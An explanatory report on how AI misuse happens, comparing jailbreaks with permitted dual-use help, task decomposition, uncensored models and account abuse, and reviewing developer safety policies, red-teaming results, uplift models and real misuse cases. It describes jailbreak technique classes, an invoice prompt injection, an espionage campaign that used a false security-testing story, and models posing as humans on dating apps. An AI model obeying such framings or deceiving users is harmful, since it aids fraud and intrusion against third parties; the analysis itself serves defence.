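# Jailbreaking as one route among many to AI misuse

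## What is AI misuse, and where do jailbreaks fit in it?

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or to break its provider's rules for users. These systems are mostly large language models, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and agents, which run such a model in a loop and let it use software tools. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in seven areas of harm, including hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance and fraud. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a way of prompting that gets a model or its filters to allow what the developer meant to block. Jailbreaking is the best-known way to misuse a model, but there are others, and in several of them the model never refuses.

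Intent separates misuse from an accident. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sorts severe risks from advanced AI partly by who, if anyone, intends harm. In misuse, the user intends harm, against the developer's wishes. In a mistake, nobody does. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might not know that a line needs maintenance, overload it and cause an outage. The paper separately covers misalignment, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and harms that arise from interactions among many parties, with no single one at fault. Shah, Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that real cases can fall into more than one group. The distinction is still useful because ordinary testing and safety engineering are effective against mistakes, but much less so against a person trying to get around them.

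Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that people kept using the first term for the second. For example, a small firm might use an AI assistant to read incoming invoices. A criminal hides an instruction in one, and the assistant, which receives documents and commands through the same channel, follows it and changes a supplier's bank details. The bookkeeper who gave the assistant the work has done nothing wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, calls this indirect prompt injection, an attack by a third party in which the model's own user is often the victim. In the same taxonomy, a jailbreak comes from the user. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of benchmarks for attacks on language models, makes the same distinction. The terms still overlap, since NIST also has a "direct"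 prompt injection that the user performs, and an injected document can contain a jailbreak.

Prompt injection is an attack on a user, not misuse by one, and the difference matters for defence. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 set-ups of monitors, which are systems that read an agent's transcript and flag harm. On prompt injections, monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while monitors that judged the agent's actions scored 0.99. Presumably a monitor that looks for a user with bad intentions does poorly when the user has none.

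### Five routes to the same fraud

Ray, a hypothetical fraudster, wants letters that seem to come from a supplier and persuade small firms to pay into a new bank account. He has five ways to get a model's help writing them.

Ray can ask for things the model's rules permit, such as a polite payment reminder, a Dutch translation of it, or an explanation of how accounts departments handle a change of bank details. Clerks ask for these every day, and nothing in the wording distinguishes Ray's requests from theirs. Such help is dual use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful ends. Dual use is common in cybersecurity, where the same search for software flaws helps both engineers who repair them and intruders who exploit them. In its notes on the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign.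 For the riskier dual-use work, such as breaking into a system to test its security, it says that the legitimate case differs from the harmful one in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. Ray's request for a payment reminder doesn't include either piece of information.

Or he can say outright that he wants to trick a bookkeeper, get a refusal, and reword the request until the refusal goes away. That is the jailbreak. NIST divides the manual techniques by the weakness they exploit. Some, such as role-play, set the model's training to follow instructions against its training to be safe. Others put the request into a form, a cipher for instance or a less common language, that the model can understand but that its safety training did not cover. (A jailbreak need not be misuse, incidentally. Anthropic invites security researchers to find jailbreaks in Fable 5 and report them.)

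Decomposition means splitting a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. Ray asks for a wholesaler's web page in one conversation, a program that fills names into letters in another, and a paragraph announcing new bank details in a third, then puts the pieces together himself. Pramod and colleagues give a formal version. Let $h$ be the harmful goal and $q_1, \ldots, q_k$ the requests. Then

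$$\bigcup_i q_i \models h \quad\text{and}\quad q_i \not\models h \text{ for every } i,$$

which is to say that the requests together accomplish the goal and no single one does. The border with permitted help is thin, since each piece, taken alone, is permitted. What marks decomposition is that the whole plan, stated openly, would meet a refusal, and that the user splits it up to keep the plan out of view.

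Ray can also leave the guarded services. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its developer's supervision. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered or trained to refuse rarely. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview for policymakers from the GPT-4 period, Clifford noted that users could often disable the filters on a downloaded model by changing a few lines of code. He also cited a study that reversed the safety training of several Llama models, Meta's open-weight family, for under $200. Once someone has posted a model altered in this way, Ray can ask it for his letter.

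That leaves account-level abuse, which means getting or keeping access through fake identities, stolen credentials, resellers or many rotating accounts. When a provider bans Ray, he comes back under another name. The new account doesn't produce his letters by itself, but it lets him continue whatever he was doing before. If he passes for a vetted professional, it can also give him access to abilities that the provider reserves for them.

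Of these, only the jailbreak has to defeat a safeguard by prompting, so misuse can happen without an attack on a model. NIST's "misuse enablement" category covers attempts to circumvent a system's technical restrictions. Ray's polite payment reminder falls outside that category because he didn't circumvent any restrictions, but it is plainly misuse by Shah and colleagues' definition.

People also combine the routes. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used the coding tool Claude Code to target roughly thirty organisations and got into a few of them. The company is confident that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored. The operators used decomposition, breaking the attack into small, innocent-looking tasks. They also put a false story in the prompt, telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm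 and was taking part in defensive testing.

How much this help matters depends on uplift, which is how much more harm a person can do with the model than with the other means they have. Ray can write one letter in his own language unaided, so a model adds little there, but it would add more if he wanted fluent letters in six languages. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, first in December 2021, when by assumption no other tool could find it, and then today, when every scanner detects it. The output is the same, but in the second case the attacker gains nothing. Uplift can also be measured against other routes to misuse. If a free uncensored model writes Ray's letter just as well, jailbreaking the strongest commercial model gives him no uplift.

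### The layers of defence

A request to a model that runs on a company's own servers can meet six barriers, though not every provider uses all of them.

Access checks determine who may use the model, and which of its abilities each account can use, before anyone sends a prompt. Shah and colleagues propose restricting models with dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses, and NIST mentions identity verification. Giving verified users access to what the provider blocks for everyone else is usually called trusted access.

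A safety classifier reads what Ray types. This is a separate AI system, usually smaller than the model, that can stop a request as it happens. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set that model's cybersecurity classifiers to block many requests that are probably benign, so that only requests that look clearly safe get through. This safety margin blocks some honest users' work, but it also means that a jailbreak that barely gets past the classifier tends to reach material inside the margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous.

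If the classifier lets the request through, the model may still refuse it. Clifford describes developers teaching models to refuse through further training on examples of how to respond to irresponsible requests, or on people's ratings of the answers. This training also makes models refuse some harmless requests. A classifier can then check the model's answer, which helps when the wording of the request hid its purpose but the answer reveals it.

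Monitoring happens afterwards and involves searching stored activity for patterns that no single exchange would reveal. It may lead to a ban. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its cybersecurity rules in the year to March 2026, some of them as a result of monitoring.

In this report, refusals and classifiers count as model-level safeguards because they decide, request by request, whether an answer goes out. Access checks, monitoring and bans work outside the single exchange and count as system-level controls. Shah and colleagues instead put classifiers at the system level, because classifiers sit outside the model. Defence in depth means stacking imperfect safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. However, the layers are not independent. NIST warns that a detection system may fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors, so a second layer can add less protection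 than its own test results suggest.

The table below shows how each layer applies to each of Ray's routes. The entries are inferred from what each layer can observe, not from measurements of how well it works.

| Route | Access checks | Classifiers and refusal | Later monitoring | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted help | Only if they expose who he is | Hardly: the rules allow each request | Yes, if a pattern emerges | Yes, once he is found |
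| Jailbreak | Only if they expose who he is | Yes: these are what he must beat | Yes | Yes, once he is found |
| Decomposition | Only if they expose who he is | Weakly: each piece looks harmless | Yes, if it joins the pieces up | Yes, once he is found |
| Uncensored model on his own computer | No | No, or he can remove them | No | No |
| Account-level abuse | Yes | No: they judge text, not identity | Yes, if it links the accounts | Until the next account |

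A provider can't stop Ray from misusing an uncensored model that he runs at home. Protection then has to come from the people he targets, such as a bookkeeper who phones the supplier before changing any bank details. NIST says more generally that society and its infrastructure can become more resilient to malicious uses of models.

### Two meanings of "jailbreak"

So how much misuse is jailbreaking? The answer depends heavily on a definition, and writers on the subject use at least two.

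In the narrow sense, a jailbreak tricks a model or a filter by prompting. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes an attacker who applies a transformation $T$ to a harmful prompt $P_{\text{harm}}$ that the model would normally refuse, producing a new prompt $P_j = T(P_{\text{harm}})$. The jailbreak succeeds if the model's answer to $P_j$ fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. Two of Ray's routes, permitted help and uncensored models, are not jailbreaks under this definition because they involve no refusal to get round. Decomposition is not one either, because $T$ turns one prompt into one prompt, whereas Ray sends several, and no single answer fulfils the original intent.

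*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on why attackers might save their techniques for stronger models, uses the broad sense. It counts as a jailbreak any technique for extracting harmful work from a model, including software that splits a harmful task across several agents. This suits the essay's purpose, because someone asking what a well-funded attacker could get out of a model has little reason to care whether the technique relies on wording or on dividing up the task.

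Some definitions fall between the narrow and broad senses. *JailBound* (2026), a method for testing models against jailbreaks, lists "input fragmentation" as a type of attack in which the harmful instruction arrives in pieces and its intent shows only after someone reassembles them. If the model joins the pieces and answers the whole, the user has tricked it by prompting, which is a jailbreak even in the narrow sense. But if Ray joins the answers himself, the model never received the harmful request. Anthropic has used the word in both senses. In its notes on Fable 5, it refers to unusual ways of prompting, while in its account of the espionage campaign, it counts both the small innocent tasks and the false story as jailbreaking.

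The share of misuse that involves jailbreaking depends on how the term is defined. Suppose an investigator sorts ten frauds by the main route to the model's help and finds that four used permitted requests, one reworded a request to get past a refusal, three split the work up, and two used an uncensored model. Any of the ten may also have relied on bought accounts. In the narrow sense, one of the ten frauds involved a jailbreak. Counting the split projects raises the total to four. If the essay's wording is taken literally, all ten count, because asking politely is also a technique, and the term no longer distinguishes jailbreaks from other misuse.

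From here on, this report uses "jailbreak" in the narrow sense. The drawback is that a low count of jailbreaks will not show that refusals are preventing misuse, because a person who splits a project into small tasks avoids refusals without triggering one. A case that uses several routes counts under each, so the espionage campaign was a jailbreak because it used a false story and a decomposition because it used small tasks.

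## How do developers weigh jailbreaks against other barriers to misuse?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework are published policies for models whose abilities could cause severe or catastrophic harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. Ray's fraudulent letters to bookkeepers fall under ordinary usage rules, and no company would use these policies to hold back a model for being good at writing such letters.

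All three companies ultimately ask whether a release makes severe harm much more likely. Resistance to jailbreaks is only one part of answering that question, but most of the published measurements are about it, which makes it more prominent than the wording of the policies would suggest.

### What the policies require

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July 2026, matches capability thresholds with safeguards. One column lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other lists what it thinks the whole industry should do. One threshold covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. For such models, Anthropic thinks the whole industry should provide a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not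 become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, either by using the product or by stealing the model's weights (the parameters needed to run a copy).

Anthropic expects that argument to need restrictions on what the model will do, quick detection of people who break the rules, or both. It also expects a strong case that users can't reliably and sustainably get around these measures by jailbreaking. So a developer could in principle rely more on detection than on refusals, but it would still have to show that detection works despite jailbreaks. The standard is higher for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons. Even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak those models reliably. The table of thresholds has no row for cyberattacks.

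Anthropic's own column is more modest. The company will keep protections at least as strong as those it introduced in 2025, which include classifiers, vetting of users who are exempt from them, attack tests and security for the model weights. It says it cannot commit to the industry column unilaterally, because a developer that stopped while others carried on might leave the world less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the original policy instead committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still required a set of safeguards for deployment above a threshold, with interim measures if those weren't ready in time.

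Anthropic's main document is now a Risk Report, published every three to six months rather than with each release, although Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis for any significantly more capable model. The chief executive and a designated officer decide whether the assessment is good enough. The policy also allows Anthropic to be more cautious than it requires. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 the company paused general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep pace.

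OpenAI uses version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with "high" capability in one of these areas must have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm before OpenAI deploys it. If the capability is "critical", the model must also have such safeguards during development. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to show how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union, but it said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

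OpenAI lists robustness, usage monitoring and trusted access as safeguards against malicious users. Robustness, which includes jailbreak resistance, means that people can't extract dangerous help. Monitoring is meant to catch those who do before they cause too much harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, argues that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework isn't much of a commitment. That seems fair, because the word "sufficiently" lets the company decide how much is enough. The trigger for safeguards is firmer and doesn't depend on jailbreaks. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model, Astra. It based this on internal evaluations of the model's abilities and on expert assessments.

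Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind reason in terms of safety cases. They take the term from the UK Ministry of Defence, which uses it for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. If a model is too weak to help with the harm in question, the developer can argue from inability, however easily people can jailbreak the model. Once the model has dangerous capabilities, the developer needs a case based on mitigations, and the evidence includes jailbreak resistance and limits on access. The paper is a research agenda from April 2025, so it is a better guide to how the company reasons than to what its Frontier Safety Framework requires today.

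### The case for a release in May 2025

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) is the fullest public example of a developer arguing that its safeguards suffice. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, was the tier for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or for which Anthropic couldn't rule this out. The standard called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the capability. Anthropic took this to mean that it had to find the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles on them. It rejected stricter readings that would require the safeguards to work every time or cover unlikely paths too. It also declined to quantify the risk because it lacked solid real-world statistics.

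The standard had seven criteria, and the table pairs each with the support Anthropic gave publicly. Red-teaming means having people attack a system to find its weaknesses.

| Criterion | What Anthropic had to show or do | Public support |
|---|---|---|
| Threat modelling | Map the ways an adversary could catastrophically misuse the system | A summary; the details are internal |
| Defence in depth | Build layers that catch what earlier layers miss | Refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, later monitoring |
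| Red-teaming | Show that realistic attackers are highly unlikely to extract dangerous help consistently | Attack tests on earlier and pre-release classifiers |
| Rapid remediation | Show that it would find and fix jailbreaks and other breaches promptly | Tests of retrained classifiers |
| Monitoring | Say in advance what evidence would show acceptable risk, and review it | A list of warning signs and a yearly reassessment |
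| Trusted users | Set rules for exemptions and give equivalent assurance by other means | Manual vetting and security requirements |
| Third-party environments | Document how the other criteria hold on partners' platforms | None; the documentation is internal |

Red-teaming is the criterion that tests jailbreak resistance directly, and remediation mostly involves repairing it. Nearly all the numbers in the report concern these two criteria because of Anthropic's threat model. Anthropic expected that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and that with refusals and classifiers in place, the most likely way to get them was a highly effective universal jailbreak. It defined this as one technique that works across most questions in the field without making the answers much worse.

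To find out how hard such a jailbreak is to make, Anthropic ran a public challenge against earlier versions of its classifiers. Players had to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours by Anthropic's estimate, and the average was 50. Even with a strategy that had worked on seven questions, the last one took three hours or more. (An earlier test, with 405 invited attackers and more than 3,000 hours of effort, produced no universal jailbreak that came close to an unguarded model's level of detail.)

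The extracted answers were also worse than those from a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic scored both on how much of the relevant detail they contained. The extracted answers scored lower on seven of the eight questions and slightly higher on the other, and the sum of their average scores on all eight was about 30% lower. Some of the gap comes from the rules, since players moved on as soon as they had a passing answer and had no reason to improve it.

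A small trial gives better evidence that a jailbreak can make a model's answers worse. Anthropic asked 24 people with a science background but no biology experience to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. Eight had only internet search, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model plus a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them. The group with the model without safeguards did significantly better than the other two. The jailbreak and search groups showed no statistically significant difference, although with eight people in each, a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed. Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks worsen answers as much.

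After the public challenge, Anthropic deployed different classifiers. They were smaller and meant to block fewer harmless requests, so they might have been easier to beat. To check, the company replayed attacks from its earlier testing. The release candidate blocked 98.3% of those that had drawn out substantial detail, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood the 3,000 hours. It also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions. These results are good, but both tests used known attacks, so they don't show how well the system would block new ones.

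The figures of 33 and 50 hours to find a new jailbreak are for people working in early 2025. In an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated red-teaming system and compared it with human submissions to its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders who report jailbreaks. The comparison used eight questions and three generations of biological-weapons classifiers. Anthropic reported that the system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, taking 24 to 48 hours where the bounties had taken weeks to months. A novice may be unable to build such a system, but for someone who has one, human hours are a poor guide to how much effort a jailbreak takes.

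Anthropic did not assume that its classifiers would hold permanently, so the 2025 case also includes a bounty and a rapid response plan. The bounty paid between $1,500 and $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, depending on its quality. For 50 hours of work, the top prize comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic recognized that the bounty would fail if jailbreaks sold for more elsewhere, and planned to monitor black markets for signs of this.

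For rapid response, the company had language models write variations on reported jailbreaks and trained a new classifier on them. It tested the method on about 16,000 prompts from its red-teaming, training on the earlier half and attacking with the later half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it took an hour or two, though deploying it could take days. The method also caused more false alarms. On one set of advanced but harmless biology questions, the share blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

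Anthropic concluded that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. That would be a serious nuisance for a weapons project that needs fresh advice every few days for months. But an attacker could ask dozens of questions in one afternoon, so the effect depends largely on whether they can know in advance what to ask. Anthropic admits that it can't be confident about this. It left threats that need only brief help out of its main analysis, and says that its protection against them is weaker.

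The report also covers ways around the safeguards that don't involve a publicly known jailbreak. An attacker might find or buy a private one, abuse a trusted user's exemption, steal the model's weights, use a copy someone else stole, or ask harmless-looking questions that add up to something useful. Anthropic judged each of these unlikely. For the harmless-looking questions, its stated reason is that it designed the classifiers to block them, but the report gives no separate test of whether they do. The listed ASL-3 measures don't include account bans, although the older baseline they build on includes "enforcement".

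According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which draws on the company's August 2026 Risk Report, the blocking classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on models. A contractor could therefore have sought help with a weapon there without a jailbreak. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access. Outside vendors vetted them, often poorly, and the setting that switched off the blocking also switched off the logging. When Anthropic later searched the transcripts, it found no clearly concerning misuse. It still raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low", because its assessment at the time had not considered these platforms.

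### From hours of effort to a level of risk

Whether fifty hours is enough depends on how long attackers are willing to keep trying and what they could do without the model. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) propose a way to work this out in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The researchers are from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other institutions, including the nonprofit Redwood Research. The paper describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant keeps the expected harm below a chosen threshold. The attackers are novices with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks.

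The developer first has experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the path to harm. Red-teamers then try to get the assistant to answer each one, and the developer records how many they get answered and how long it takes. The red-teamers may use any method, such as rewording a request, breaking it into parts (decomposition), combining pieces of several answers, or buying a jailbreak on the black market. The results therefore measure the effort needed to get past the safeguards by any route through the assistant, not only by jailbreaks in the narrow sense.

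An uplift model turns that cost into risk. Let $a$ be the expected number of attempts (per year, if the result is to be a yearly risk) and $D$ the expected damage from one that succeeds. Attackers differ in how much time $T$ they will invest, and $f_T(t)$ is the probability density of that time. Let $p_A(t)$ be the chance of success for someone who invests time $t$ in a scenario $A$. The risk in that scenario is

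$$R(A) = aD\int_0^\infty p_A(t)\, f_T(t)\, dt.$$

The scenarios are no assistant at all, an assistant without safeguards, and the assistant with its safeguards. The uplift is the risk that the safeguarded assistant adds:

$$U = R(A_{\text{post}}) - R(A_{\text{none}}).$$

Experts estimate $a$, $D$, $f_T$ and the chance of success with no assistant. For the assistant without safeguards, they use tests of the model's dangerous capabilities. The red-team results come in at one place only. If an attacker sends $Q$ requests per day to an assistant without safeguards, then $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. Let $E(r)$ be the extra time needed to evade the safeguards for those $r$ requests. Then

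$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\frac{r}{Q}\right).$$

In the model, safeguards delay an attacker's progress. Suppose an attacker makes 50 requests at five a day, which takes ten days, and evading the safeguards for those requests takes another fifteen. On day 25, he has the same chance of success that he would have had on day 10 without the safeguards. The added effort lowers risk because an attacker who gives up sooner, say on day 20, never reaches that chance.

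Bans are measured separately because red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend their hours opening new ones instead of looking for weaknesses, and the results would be erratic. In the main test, the developer therefore bans nobody. It tells red-teamers when they would have been banned and adds time to their scores. A second red team determines how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks and open new accounts. Experts then adjust the figure for methods a red team can't legally use, which presumably include stolen accounts. The total evasion time is the time spent getting answers plus a time penalty for each ban, and the size of the penalty depends wholly on how hard accounts are to replace.

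Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but argue that a developer can choose the inputs so that the resulting errors overstate the risk.

- Novices succeed only if they put in at least the two weeks that make an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over time.
- Attempts are independent of one another.
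- The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes.
- Attackers send the requests they would have sent to an assistant without safeguards, in the same order, and just spend longer on them.
- They aim for a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more.

The assumption that the number of attempts is fixed is the hardest to defend as cautious. A well-publicised jailbreak might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried, and safeguards with a strong reputation might deter others from trying. The model includes neither effect unless the experts account for it in their estimate of $a$.

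The hypothetical developer continues red-teaming after release, because far more people are then looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. If the forecast risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden appearance of a universal jailbreak that made the safeguards useless. With their example settings, risk took three months to cross the threshold, because attempts at misuse take a long time. Anthropic's 2025 report includes a similar deadline of 30 days to investigate and take corrective action after a significant change.

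The argument depends on harm being slow, and Clymer and colleagues concede that it is hard to make for threats where a few requests do serious damage. They also call their uplift model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. The model covers only novices on one path to harm, which excludes state-backed groups like the one in Anthropic's espionage case. The developer has to show by other means, mainly expert judgement, that the assistant can't add much risk in any other way. Even so, a rough model of this kind can show which safeguard hinders an attacker most, which a list of seven criteria can't do.

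### An illustrative calculation

All the figures here are invented. An attacker needs 200 answers from a guarded model and has spent 40 hours finding a jailbreak that gets them. Each answer carries a 5% chance that the provider bans the account, so the attacker should expect $200 \times 0.05 = 10$ bans.

Suppose a provider checks identities, and an attacker takes five hours to build a false one for each new account. Ten bans then add 50 hours of work, which is more than the jailbreak took. If the attacker can instead buy a resold account in 15 minutes, the same ten bans add 2.5 hours, even though the provider's detection is equally good.

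Estimating risk from these hours requires more assumptions, which are also invented and loosely follow the uplift model. The rest of the project takes 160 hours, and nobody can succeed without the AI model. The time attackers are willing to work is spread evenly between 100 and 300 hours, and everyone willing to work long enough to finish has the same chance of success.

| Safeguards the attacker faces | Hours spent on evasion | Total hours | Attackers patient enough to finish |
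|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 160 | 70% |
| Jailbreak needed, no bans | 40 | 200 | 50% |
| Jailbreak needed, bans, accounts cost 5 hours | 90 | 250 | 25% |
| Jailbreak needed, bans, accounts cost 15 minutes | 42.5 | 202.5 | 49% |

Since nobody succeeds without the model, the last column is proportional to the uplift. Bans halve the risk that remains after the jailbreak barrier when accounts are costly, but remove only about one percentage point when accounts are cheap. A developer that tested only its refusals and classifiers would report 40 hours in either case and miss this difference.

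The arithmetic leaves out several factors, some of which favour the provider. The evidence that leads a provider to ban an account for a jailbreak can also help it repair the weakness. In Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical system, the developer retrains its models every 24 hours on the jailbreaks it has identified. If the ten bans lead to a single repair that forces the attacker to search for another 40 hours, that search takes him sixteen times as long as getting all ten resold accounts. The 5% could also change, because a provider that links the new accounts to the old ones can ban them sooner. Counting hours also leaves out the money that bans cost the attacker and the risk that the provider reports him to the police.

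Ten is also an average, so one attacker might lose five accounts and another fifteen. The calculation also assumes that everyone continues to the 200th answer. If someone gives up after the third ban, he never faces the other seven, and that ban has done far more for the provider than delay him by 15 minutes.

Other attackers will switch models. If an uncensored model could supply the same 200 answers after ten hours of setup, a sensible attacker would use it whether the guarded model took 90 hours or 42.5, and making accounts more expensive would protect nobody. The uplift model partly accounts for this, because its baseline is what attackers could do if the developer had never released the assistant, which can include using other companies' models. It doesn't account for an attacker who starts on the guarded model, loses three accounts and takes the remaining questions to another model.

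## What do records of real misuse show about how people got a model's help?

The calculations in the previous section assume an attacker who wants something the model is built to withhold. Records of real misuse give some idea of how often that is true. They come mainly from news stories and AI companies' published accounts of people they have banned. Nobody compiled these records to find out how people got past safeguards, so they only partly answer the question. They do include many cases in which a model helped without anyone having to trick it.

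### Misuse in the news, 2023 to 2024

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to count the ways people misuse generative AI. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, used a tool that collects posts and articles from millions of sources, including X, Reddit and news sites. They added their own keyword search, covering January 2023 to early March 2024. After removing duplicates and irrelevant stories, they had 191 cases. Two of them independently read each report and noted which tactics the people in it had used.

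The study distinguishes exploiting a system's capabilities from compromising the system. Someone who clones a politician's voice or fills a website with fake articles is exploiting capabilities, because the system does what its developer built it to do. Compromise means attacking the system itself, such as by jailbreaking it or corrupting its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation. In one, a finance worker paid fraudsters $25 million after a video call with AI-generated versions of several colleagues. Activity such as political campaigns using undisclosed AI images to flatter their candidate often didn't break the tools' terms of service.

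Jailbreaks account for only four of the 249 tactic counts (1.6%) in the study's breakdown by goal, where one case could involve several tactics. All four were research demonstrations. However, Marchal and colleagues define jailbreaking as removing a model's restrictions completely, and they classify smaller tricks as prompt injection. In their example of a prompt injection, someone got ChatGPT to list problematic websites by asking which ones to avoid, which is a jailbreak in the narrow sense. Adding all 11 prompt injections brings the total to 15 (6%), but those were research demonstrations too. The only two compromises outside research were an uncensored chatbot and a tool that lets artists spoil their images for AI training.

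The real share of misuse that involved a jailbreak could be higher than 1.6%. A reporter who hears a fake recording usually can't see what its maker typed, so if making it took a jailbreak, the study would still classify the case as impersonation. Most of the cases also don't involve chatbots. Text accounts for 78 of the 258 links that the study draws between tactics and media, and most impersonations relied on voice or video tools. Marchal and colleagues warn that jailbreaks may be happening without publicity. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it ends before people were handing whole projects to AI agents on any significant scale.

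### 832 banned accounts

AI companies can often read conversations that reporters can't. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that their employer, Anthropic, banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. These are a subset of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because the researchers knew enough about each one to classify its activity. They summarised what each account had done, extracted the hacking techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave them 13,873 observed actions.

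Most of these people used Claude to prepare attacks. About two thirds of the accounts, 560, used it to develop malware, and nearly as many used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had the highest average risk score, 56 out of 100, compared with 47 for the whole group. To calculate the score, Guru and colleagues add ratings of the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible damage. They add the ratings instead of multiplying them so that someone who builds working malware still gets a substantial score even with no known victim. The score therefore measures how concerning an account is rather than how likely its attack is to succeed.

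The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. For every 100 low-risk accounts in the data, there were about 50 higher-risk ones in the first half and 128 in the second. If better detection explained the whole rise and the users hadn't changed, the company would have had to become about two and a half times as good at finding higher-risk accounts, relative to low-risk ones. That seems a lot for half a year, but the analysis doesn't rule it out.

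The figures don't show how people got the model's help, because ATT&CK classifies what attackers do to their victims and doesn't cover what they tell a model. The largest category, "defense evasion", covers 84% of the accounts and means hiding from the victim's security measures, not evading Claude's safeguards. The data record all 560 malware developers the same way, whether they asked for malware outright, posed as security testers, or asked for one harmless-looking function at a time.

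### How three operations got their help

Reports on single cases cover far fewer people but describe more of what they told the model. In its full report on the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, Anthropic calls role-play the key to getting Claude to take part. The operators told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Their software then gave separate instances of Claude small tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a stolen password worked. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in mainly to approve the next stage, for example before Claude moved from scanning a system to breaking in.

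This jailbreak wasn't exotic. The operators described themselves in the same words honest security testers use, and the story worked because nobody checked it. Anthropic doesn't report how many requests, if any, Claude refused. It says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its busiest, the campaign sent several requests per second, faster than a human could type. Claude's help was also less reliable than a reader might infer from the percentages. Claude sometimes reported credentials that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results.

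In the dating-app case from Anthropic's September 2026 report, the operator hardly had to bypass any safeguards. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human, but Claude played about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas chatted with at least 25,000 people, in about 2.4 million messages. Customers used up a quota as they chatted and bought refills with in-app coins. The studio hired real people for the things Claude couldn't do, such as live video calls, which made the rest of the profiles more believable.

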